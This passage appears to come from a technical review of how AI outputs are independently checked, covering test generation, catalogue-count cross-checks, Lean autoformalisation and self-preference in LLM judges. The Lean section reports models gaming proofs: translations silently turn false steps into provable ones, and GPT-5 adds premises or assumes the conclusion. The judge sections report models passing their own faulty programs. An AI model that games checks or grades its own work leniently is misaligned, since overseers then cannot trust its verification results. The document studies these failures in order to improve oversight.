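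Once the code was in the prompt, the task description made little difference. Tests based on both the description and the code detected 13.2 points fewer faults on average than tests based on the description alone, and tests based only on the code detected 15.1 points fewer. Having the model summarise the program, reason step by step or question its own tests did not close the gap. On one of the three sets of problems, even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than the full description with the code.

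The likely cause is wrong expected values. Suppose a faulty program returns 24 for the shirt problem, when the correct answer is 36. A test that uses this input reaches the fault, but detects it only if the test's expected value is 36. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, although they often reached the fewest. The tests written after the code must therefore have reached many faults and then accepted the wrong output. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected values directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of code the tests ran explained the gap. With one prompting method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults.

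Both conditions used the same form, a set of tests, so the difference came from what the model had already seen. This is the common influence that Salako and Strigini added to the theory of software versions. Removing it helped, but the separate tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may have happened because the model misread the task again, and others because the tests never tried the right input, but the experiment can't distinguish these causes. It also used only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how often either kind of test would reject a correct one.

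### Seven counts that agreed

A 2026 case shows how two different programs can confirm the same misreading. People wrote the software, so this was not a model checking its own work, but a later experiment gave models the same task.

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). Rovai's software counted each of seven kinds of discrepancy between them in two ways. A Python program used the catalogue files, while queries in SPARQL, a language for searching data stored as a graph, used a graph of more than two million facts built from those files. The software stopped with an error if any pair of counts differed. In the published run, all seven pairs agreed, but three of the counts were wrong.

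| Count | Python | SPARQL | Later reference count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects still in orbit in one catalogue and gone in the other | 932 | 932 | 220 |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 900 | 622 |
| Objects whose lost tracking CelesTrak does not record | 1,104 | 1,104 | 1,094 |

The largest error came from misreading GCAT's status codes. Both methods imported the same list of codes for objects that had left orbit and treated every other code as "still in orbit". But a GCAT code names the event that ended one phase of an object's history. The code for docking, for example, means that the object stopped flying separately, whether or not it is still in orbit. GCAT's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends with its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the software counted them as a contradiction. Of the 932 supposed contradictions,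 640 involved codes for such transitions, including 500 for docking or attachment.

Both methods used the same list and the same rule, so they could not disagree about a code, whatever the object. Rovai points out that this is worse than usual in N-version programming, where teams can at least read a specification differently. A third check added false reassurance. It returned 3,564 results, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but it selected the same items from the same graph, so it would have matched even if all the counts had been wrong.

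The other two errors also came from misunderstanding the source. The software had never fetched one of GCAT's four main files, so it reported 278 objects in that file as missing. It had also overlooked a CelesTrak field that records lost tracking for ten of the 1,104 objects.

Rovai found the errors on a second look at the data, partly by reading GCAT's documentation, and published a corrected count of 261 contradictions, which was also wrong. The correction treated every object that had exploded or collided as destroyed, but GCAT's definitions allow an object to survive a collision, and an exploded object's record continues as a piece of debris. The objects' later history was in another file that the software had never read. Using it removed 42 objects from the count and added one, giving 220. A different GCAT file, which lists each object's latest phase, gives 219, and 208 objects appear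 in both counts. The reference count of 220 is therefore well supported but could still change.

Rovai also wrote an automatic check that every status code in the data has an assigned meaning. It flags nine codes in the original software but none in the first correction, which gave every code a meaning but got two wrong. Most of the trouble would have been avoided if the software had left unclassified any code missing from its lists. It would then have counted 208 contradictions, and the later histories confirm all of them.

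### Asking a model for an independent count

Rovai then tested whether a model would write a better second method. Each prompt contained the original faulty code and asked for another way to calculate the disputed count. One version made a neutral request, one asked for an "independent" method, and one forbade sharing code with the original. Two more versions repeated the last two requests and added GCAT's definitions of the status codes. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each answered all five versions five times, for 75 programs in total.

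Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932. To find out which objects they had counted, Rovai also ran the programs on an artificial catalogue in which each combination of a GCAT code and a CelesTrak record had a different number of objects (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). A count of 5 could then come only from the first and third combinations. Together with the real data, this showed that all 72 had counted the same combinations as the faulty code, although their names, structures and comments were new.

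Supplying the definitions made almost no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them returned 932. Comments in the remaining program, by Opus 5.5, correctly stated that an exploded object continues as debris, but its comparison still treated such objects as the faulty code did. It gave no total on the real data because it stopped at codes the definitions did not cover. Of the two other exceptions, one program misread the file and returned 0. The second, also by Opus 5.5, stopped and listed the codes with no assigned meaning, and was the only one of the 75 programs that would have exposed the original fault.

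These rates come from one task and one family of models, so they are weak evidence of how often other models would do this. The models had no tools and could not fetch the missing file. Every prompt included the faulty code, so the experiment shows how readily the models copied the code's interpretation, but not what they would have written from the definitions alone. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that hiding the code would have helped, and testing this would require only one more version of the prompt.

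### From a reasoning step to a formal claim

Mathematical reasoning allows a stricter second step. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every inference. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language like Lean.

The system that Liu and colleagues built splits a model's solution into steps and has another model, GPT-4o, turn each step into a separate claim. What the solution has already established becomes the premises, and the result of the step becomes the conclusion. A third model then searches for a proof, which Lean checks. For the last step of the shirt problem, the claim is:

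- Premises: sale price = 14.40, and sale price = 0.4 × original price
- Conclusion: original price = 36

Each step ends in one of four outcomes: it needs no check, the translation fails, the search finds a proof, or the search finds none.

An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written but, as *Magenta* (2026) explains, not that the formal statement represents the original problem and answer. The factor 0.4 is the translator's interpretation of "60% off". If the translator had written 0.6 instead, Lean would accept a proof that the price was 24. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore treats a Lean result as strong evidence only if the formal claim covers the same step as the original and has the same meaning.

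A failed search is harder to interpret because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the search may have stopped too soon. A proof of the opposite claim would rule out the last possibility, but it would not show whether the error was in the step or the translation.

A right answer can fail because it was translated wrongly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, describe a problem in which someone needs at least 550 doughnuts, sold only by the dozen at 7.49 dollars. The right answer is 46 dozens, or 344.54 dollars. One translation model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, wrote a statement in which each doughnut cost 7.49 dollars. Lean rejected the statement because of a separate technical error, but the statement would still have been false with that error fixed.

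Lean's results in *Safe* were informative but far from decisive. Of 43,652 reasoning steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and the proof search succeeded on 81% of those. A judge model rated 18.6% of the valid statements as a poor match for the original step. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps where the search failed. The difference is small partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps.

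Choosing answers by their Lean verdicts still worked better than a majority vote. When Llama 3.1 gave five answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority answer was right 50.5% of the time. Choosing the answer whose pattern of Lean outcomes a small trained network scored highest raised this to 55.1%. A separate model trained to score reasoning steps reached 58.1%, and combining the two methods gave 60.0%. The Lean check used much more computation than the vote, averaging about seven proof attempts per step, and all these models are now old. But the combined result suggests that the formal check caught some errors the scoring model missed.

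### Translations that repair the error

A formal check can also miss an error of execution if the model corrects the error while translating its finished solution. Suppose the solution contains the step 14.40 / 0.4 = 34. If the translator notices the slip and writes 36, Lean proves a true claim and the wrong step passes. If the model instead solves the shirt problem again in code, correcting an earlier misreading exposes the mistake, because the new answer differs from the old one.

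*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls it silent correction when a translation turns a wrong step into a true claim, and error induction when it turns a right step into a false one. In semantic drift, the translation changes what the step says but keeps a right step true or a wrong step false.

To measure the first two, the researchers took 12,784 correct reasoning steps and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. A panel of models judged that the change had worked in 97.8% of cases. The systems under test then translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has almost certainly corrected the step. These cases give a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because the prover sometimes finds neither a proof nor a refutation, and the test cannot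 detect semantic drift.

All four models trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which most reliably turned true steps into provable statements, was also the most likely to correct false ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors this way less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training causes these corrections, because a model trained to produce provable statements learns to repair anything that isn't provable.

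The correction can be hard to see. One step included the condition 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers made the step false by changing a 45 to a 51. Kimina declared x a real number in the original version but a whole number in the changed one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

Natural human mistakes show the same pattern. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks proofs written by students, experts found unfaithful handling in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps, which the check was meant to catch. Some of the students' errors stopped the Lean statement from compiling, that is, from passing Lean's check that it is well formed. The system then revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the error, despite a prompt to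 preserve the student's meaning.

A model can also change the premises when it writes the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. When a model wrote the translation and proof together, the study found no sign of systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. In another condition, the model finalized its translation before writing the proof in a separate step. GPT-5 added new premises in 107 of these proofs, and in 59 of the 105 that the researchers classified, it assumed the conclusion.

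A program can detect added premises by comparing the fixed translation with the final proof, but it cannot detect a misreading in the translation itself, where DeepSeek-R1's errors tended to occur. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge model that reviewed the translations missed the error.

### Testing whether a translation is faithful

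In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) distinguish the aim of translation, equivalence of meaning, from the computable test used to approximate it. When a person has already written a correct formal statement, the test can be strict. Lean tries to derive the new statement and this reference from each other, and if it succeeds in both directions, the two are equivalent. A model checking a fresh answer has no such reference, so it needs another test.

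One option is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of multiplying the recurring decimal 0.666… by 6. GPT-4 translated the decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. A theorem prover can group the two correct statements together even when they use different variable names, and the method then selects the largest group.

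This is self-consistency applied to translations. Wu and colleagues found that Kimina-Autoformalizer matched the human-written statement on 35.1% of problems in one benchmark with a single attempt and on 45.9% with a vote over 16 attempts. On a harder benchmark of combinatorics problems, voting raised the rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%. As with any vote, the misreading "60% of" would win if the model usually read the shirt problem that way.

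Li and colleagues also translated each formal statement back into English and scored how similar it was to the original. This can catch translations that are logically equivalent but useless. In the decimal example, a prover treats the bare statement 4 = 4 as equivalent to the correct translation, but its English version contains nothing from the original problem. The two methods worked best together. Translating back may still miss a small change in wording that greatly changes the meaning. For example, "60% of the original price" and "60% off the original price" differ by one letter and would probably score as very similar.

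A more demanding test is to look for a case that satisfies the formal premises but not the conclusion. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a large Lean project in which the AI agent writing the proofs reviewed three false statements several times without noticing they were false. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs. A person found the problem by constructing counterexamples to the statements. *AI4SLT* recommends having a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, and rechecking the statement whenever a proof keeps failing.

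### How often current translations are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translation on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They ran several systems, including an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and use error messages to revise its work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each translation that compiled meant the same as the original. For two newer models, which worked without tools, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

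| Translator | Statements that compiled | Statements that the judges accepted | Confirmed errors among compiling statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% |

Human reviewers confirmed the agent's errors. For the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejected translations and attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. On an earlier set with human labels, this review found 47 of 57 errors. The last column is also a lower bound, because it covers only translations that the judges rejected. Both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations. Still, missed errors among the rejections would be too few to explain the fall from 27% to around 1%.

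Error messages from Lean caused many of the older agent's mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The messages helped overall, but the number of compiled statements the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. As in *LeanSide*, revising a statement until it compiles can change its meaning.

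A formal translation can also look literal and still be unfaithful. In one textbook exercise, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent wrote almost exactly that in Lean, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every premise without containing the identity. One judge model gave this translation 10 out of 10 for faithfulness and the other gave it 6, while three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

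As translators improve, a larger share of the judge's alarms become false. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones (m = f = 10%). If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. The formula applies to any checker, so when a model rarely errs, its checker must raise very few false alarms for most of its rejections to be correct.

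The newer models' low error rates were measured on textbook statements, nearly all of them true. A check on reasoning depends on how faithfully a model translates false steps, and both *FaithformBench* and *LeanSide* found that models have particular trouble with these. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the *FaithformBench* test with these two models would show whether they still repair the errors that the check is meant to find.

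## Disguising a model's own answer before it judges it

Another way to change the representation is to keep the problem the same but hide who wrote the answer. This is meant to stop a model from judging its own work too leniently.

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rank other models, score answers during training, or pick the best of several attempts. The judge may score one answer at a time, check an answer against each item on a list of criteria (a rubric), or pick the better of two answers. Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

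Self-preference can have several causes. Suppose a model has answered 10 to the planks problem, another model has answered 8, and the first model judges the pair and picks 10. It may be responding to its own style, such as familiar word choices. A label may identify the answer as its own, or the answer may appear in the conversation as its own earlier turn. Or the model may work through the problem again, treat the planks like water, and reach 10 again, in which case it would pick 10 whoever had written it.

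Paraphrasing an answer can remove the familiar style and any clues to authorship in the wording. A label has to be removed separately, by a program that deletes it or starts a new conversation. None of these steps changes the belief that planks behave like water, because a paraphrase that keeps the answer's meaning also keeps the 10.

### Whether models recognise their own text

Disguising a model's answer helps only if the model could otherwise detect that the answer was its own, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models were close to chance at naming which of ten models had written a text, and most rarely said that a text was their own. But a model may respond differently to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models' predictions of the next word are more certain after their own text than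 after another model's, even when all the models write in the voice of a pirate.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models' ability to recognise their own text goes together with a preference for it. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found that models trying to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best. If so, it is hard to tell whether a judge that claims an answer as its own recognises it or only agrees with it.

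### Two synonyms and a full paraphrase

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested authorship obfuscation, which means altering a text to hide who wrote it, on reading comprehension. Five models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with the passage in view. Mahbub and Feng kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

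The most important cases for checking are those where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competing answer is right. A judge that picks its own answer in these cases has missed an error even though it was shown a correct answer. The three larger models were much less accurate on these cases than overall. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer to be better in 73% of all its comparisons, but it was actually better in 66%.

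A separate model disguised the judge's own answer by replacing two words with synonyms. The judges then picked the rival's correct answer more often. The table gives the results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added later.

| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer, no disguise | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
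| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Clumsier writing probably doesn't explain the change. The same synonyms had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, and human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. But the disguise also made some judges reject their own correct answers. Counting both the cases where a judge's own answer was right and those where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, 2.8%.

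Most of the missed errors remained after the swap. Three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral-Small identified its own answer in only 8% of recognition tests, so it is very unlikely to have been favouring answers it recognised as its own.

Although two synonyms may help a little, paraphrasing a whole answer increased self-preference in Mahbub and Feng's experiment. They had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, which put both answers in the judge's own wording. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often than with no disguise, and they also became better at identifying their own answers. The researchers' explanation is that once the answers no longer differed in style, the judges went by content and chose the one they agreed with.

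Rewording a model's answer can make the model a more independent judge of it by countering the model's preference for its own style, which makes it miss more of its own errors. But rewording can't help when the model misses an error because it shares the misreading that produced it, since the error then looks right. In the same way, translating a program into Rust didn't correct the choice of the wrong circle.

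In the paraphrase experiment, however, the judge wrote the paraphrase itself and may have weakened an argument it disagreed with. The human annotators compared answers before and after the synonym swap, so their verdict doesn't rule this out. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would be a cleaner test.

Mahbub and Feng also put style and belief in conflict by pairing the judge's chosen option with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges moved towards the rival's correct option when their own reasoning supported it. The weaker judges moved towards their own wrong option when the rival's reasoning supported it. Mahbub and Feng interpret the stronger judges' behaviour as a preference for their own writing. But the same pattern would appear if every judge preferred the better argument, since stronger models tend to write better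 arguments.

On programming problems, a separate model rewrote the judge's code in another style without changing its output. This made two Llama judges more accurate when they compared their code with that of some other models, and never made them less accurate. For example, when its own program was faulty and GPT-4o's was correct, Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-4o's 39% of the time before the rewrite and 50% after. The rewritten program still had the same bug, and the judge failed to choose the correct program in the other half of these cases.

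### Telling self-preference from poor judging

A model may often prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each judge's verdicts with a gold standard, the majority view of three other models. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that the gold standard awards to it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. The gold standard awarded Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen showed no self-preference by this measure, even though Llama awarded it only 50.0%.

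Chen and colleagues also had a separate model rewrite both answers in the same style, which is close to the cleaner test suggested above. With an "attractive" style, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. So a fuller disguise can reduce self-preference further. This result may differ from Mahbub and Feng's because the requests were open-ended, so the judge had less of a fixed answer to agree with.

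Their measure is also flawed because it counts poor judging as self-preference. Suppose a weak model's answers are worse than its rival's in 90% of cases, but it can't tell good answers from bad, so it picks at random. It picks its own answer 50% of the time when it should do so only 10% of the time, which the measure counts as a bias of 40 points. Chen and colleagues found a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in one comparison.

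Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate self-preference from confusion on hard questions. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge would still vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, which had also lost to the reference, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for that one. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question should vote for either bad answer about equally often, so they count as self-preference only the extra probability that it votes for its own.

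The researchers applied the control to four earlier experiments, including Mahbub and Feng's, with 37,448 pairs of answers in all. The table shows five of the results. Its middle column of figures is the first column minus the last.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
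| Llama-3.1-8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. On average, confusion about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments. With that confusion accounted for, many judges had zero or negative self-preference left, but some of the larger models kept about a third of their original bias. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict did not reliably reduce the remaining bias.

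A model can have little preference for its own answers and still be much worse at checking them than at checking another model's. The control tests whether a judge does worse on its own errors than on other models' errors on the same questions, and it uses only questions the judge got wrong. In ordinary use, all of a model's own errors fall on such questions, but some of another model's errors fall on questions the judge can answer. Suppose model X accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 36% of model Y's wrong answers to the same questions, a preference of only 4 points. Suppose also that half of Y's errors fall on questions X can answer, and that X accepts only 5% of those. X then accepts 20.5% of Y's errors overall, about half the rate for its own. Roytburg and colleagues subtract the effect of which questions the errors fall on, which is right for studying narcissism, but someone choosing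 a checker needs to count it.

### Self-preference on tests with definite answers

Difficulty doesn't explain every case. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass individual unit tests. Running the programs gave the true answers. The table gives the false acceptance rates for five judges. The last column leaves out programs by models from the judge's own family.

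| Judge | Its own failures passed | Other models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was twenty times as likely to pass its own failures as those of an unrelated model. Pombal and colleagues then compared GPT-5's programs with those of three other strong models, using only the tests that both programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures. Judges in general also find GPT-5's bugs harder to spot, but the gap remained large among programs of similar difficulty.

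The exact ratio is uncertain because GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and with about 32 tests per problem, the failures may come from just a few programs. All these models are also more than a year old.

These results fit a repeated misreading of the problem at least as well as a preference for the model's own work. If GPT-5 misread the problem in the same way when writing its program and when judging it, the faulty program would look correct. Another model's program could fail the same test because of a different bug, which GPT-5 would notice.

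Some evidence also supports recognition as an explanation for the bias. Among nine open models, the bias on programs appeared only when the judge identified the program as its own. The judge was then 1.88 times as likely to pass a failing program as it was to pass one by an unrelated model. When it didn't recognise its own program, the ratio was 0.72. But if Davidson and colleagues are right, a judge may claim a program because it approves of it, which would produce the same split without any recognition.

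Not all models favour themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers to which two separate judges had given nearly equal scores. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs by other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Hiding authorship from a model that favours others could make it more lenient towards its own answers.

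### Labels that name the author

The experiments above mostly left the judge to work out authorship from the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested authorship labels separately from writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. No model had written any of the sentences, so the judges had no style to recognise. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

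Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher marks than other models' selections. But models that chose well received high marks from nearly every judge. The researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

Self-preference returned when the prompt labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's work. Half of these labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the self-label than with the other-label, while who had really made them changed the score by only 0.02. Compared with the same judges' unlabelled scores, the self-label added about 0.15 points on average and the other-label took away about 0.28, though the pattern varied by judge.

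| Judges | Effect of "self" label | Effect of "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and two Qwen3.6 models | +0.08 to +0.30 | −0.20 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.28 and +0.44 | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.5 | No reliable change | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The effect was smaller for full research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Compared with the other-label, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

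When a model checks its answer in the same conversation, the answer appears as its own turn, which in effect labels it as the model's own. These experiments suggest that moving the answer to a new conversation would make many judges slightly stricter, and that attributing it to another model would make them stricter still. A stricter judge is not necessarily a better one, and Chae and colleagues could not measure whether a label helps a judge tell right from wrong, because neither stories nor proposals have right answers.

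Naming particular models has less predictable effects. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on cybersecurity plans and found no significant self-preference across four judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed only a document's filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and had three current models score the writing out of 10. On four of Popov's own texts, the judges showed no consistent preference for their own family's name over a rival's, with average effects ranging from −0.10 to +0.05 points.

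Those averages hide large differences between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher when it was labeled as Claude's instead of a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. In one small test, the Claude label raised a text's score when the text was in the prompt but lowered it when the judge opened the same text as a file.

In a second study, the three models wrote 90 texts and judged all of them. The first column of figures below shows how much higher a judge scored its own family's unlabelled texts than its general strictness and the writer's quality would predict. The second shows how much a judge's score for its own family's texts changed when they were labelled with that family's name instead of a rival's.

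| Judge | Own text, no label | Own name instead of a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For all three, the text had a much larger effect than the name on it, so deleting the name would leave most of the bias. Paraphrasing might remove more, but only if the judges were responding to style rather than to a shared idea of what good writing contains.

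Disguising a model's answer with a false label is riskier than leaving it unlabeled. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models chose between literary texts, and they picked AI-written texts 25.8 percentage points more often when the texts were falsely labeled as human-written than when they were labeled correctly. A developer who disguised a model's answer as a person's work could therefore make the judge more lenient. Popov recommends scrambling any identifying data before the judge sees the document.

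### How much a disguise can remove

In a hypothetical case, a model gives 100 wrong answers and would make the same mistake again on 60 of them. When it judges those 60, it accepts 90%, whether or not it knows they are its own. The other 40 are slips it wouldn't repeat, and it accepts 50% of them when it knows they are its own and 20% when it doesn't. In total, it accepts 74 of the wrong answers (54 + 20) without a disguise and 62 (54 + 8) with a perfect one.

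The disguise is worth using because it takes little effort and helps the judge catch 12 more errors. But even if it led the judge to catch every slip, 54 wrong answers would still pass. The real proportions will vary with the model and the task, but 60 repeated mistakes is not an extreme assumption, given how often Jin and colleagues' models repeated their errors.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely is impossible, because the judge's verdicts would have to stop depending on its beliefs about what is correct. A judge needs those beliefs to judge anything. Hiding the author can stop the judge from giving an answer undeserved credit, but it doesn't give the judge any knowledge that the generator lacked. For example, a model that thinks planks can be joined end to end will still accept the answer 10 when it appears to come from someone else.

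## Hiding the answer, narrowing the question and adding evidence

A developer can also keep the representation the same and change what the checker sees or has to decide. The developer can hide the earlier conversation or the proposed answer from the checker, ask it a narrower question than "is this right?", or give it tools to find facts that the generator never looked up.

The mildest of these changes is to start a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A review in the original session scored 27.1%. A review in a new session, where the model was given only the finished text, scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to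 chance. Reviewing a second time in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

This is weak evidence either way. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because its records may not be genuine model output, and including it would have made the new session look significantly better. The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself, so the experiment can't show whether a new session exposes a model's own misreadings. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), hid the original request from three reviewers built on other models, and their scores changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points.

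### Accepting one's own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues designed VeriMap, an audit of medical image questions, to find out what a useful check needs. Six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding, drawn from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context that included the image and the question. On average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. They accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

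The medical subject matter explains part of this. When the researchers compared samples of medical and everyday images, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on the medical ones. The 71.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how models check images in general.

Results from Phi-4, one of the six, show that a favourable verdict can mean little. The researchers took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and proposed a different answer to each question. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

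A checker this lenient will accept errors no matter which model made them, so VeriMap measured dependence separately. It used the design described earlier, in which every model judges every model's wrong answers, and collected 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. The result is an odds ratio for each checker, adjusted for how lenient the checker is and how plausible the errors are. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it, and the ratio compares these odds for the checker's own errors with those for other models' errors.

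The ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.32 and 90% at a ratio of 8.53. The table also gives results from a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often each checker accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after similar adjustments.

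| Checker | Odds ratio, own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
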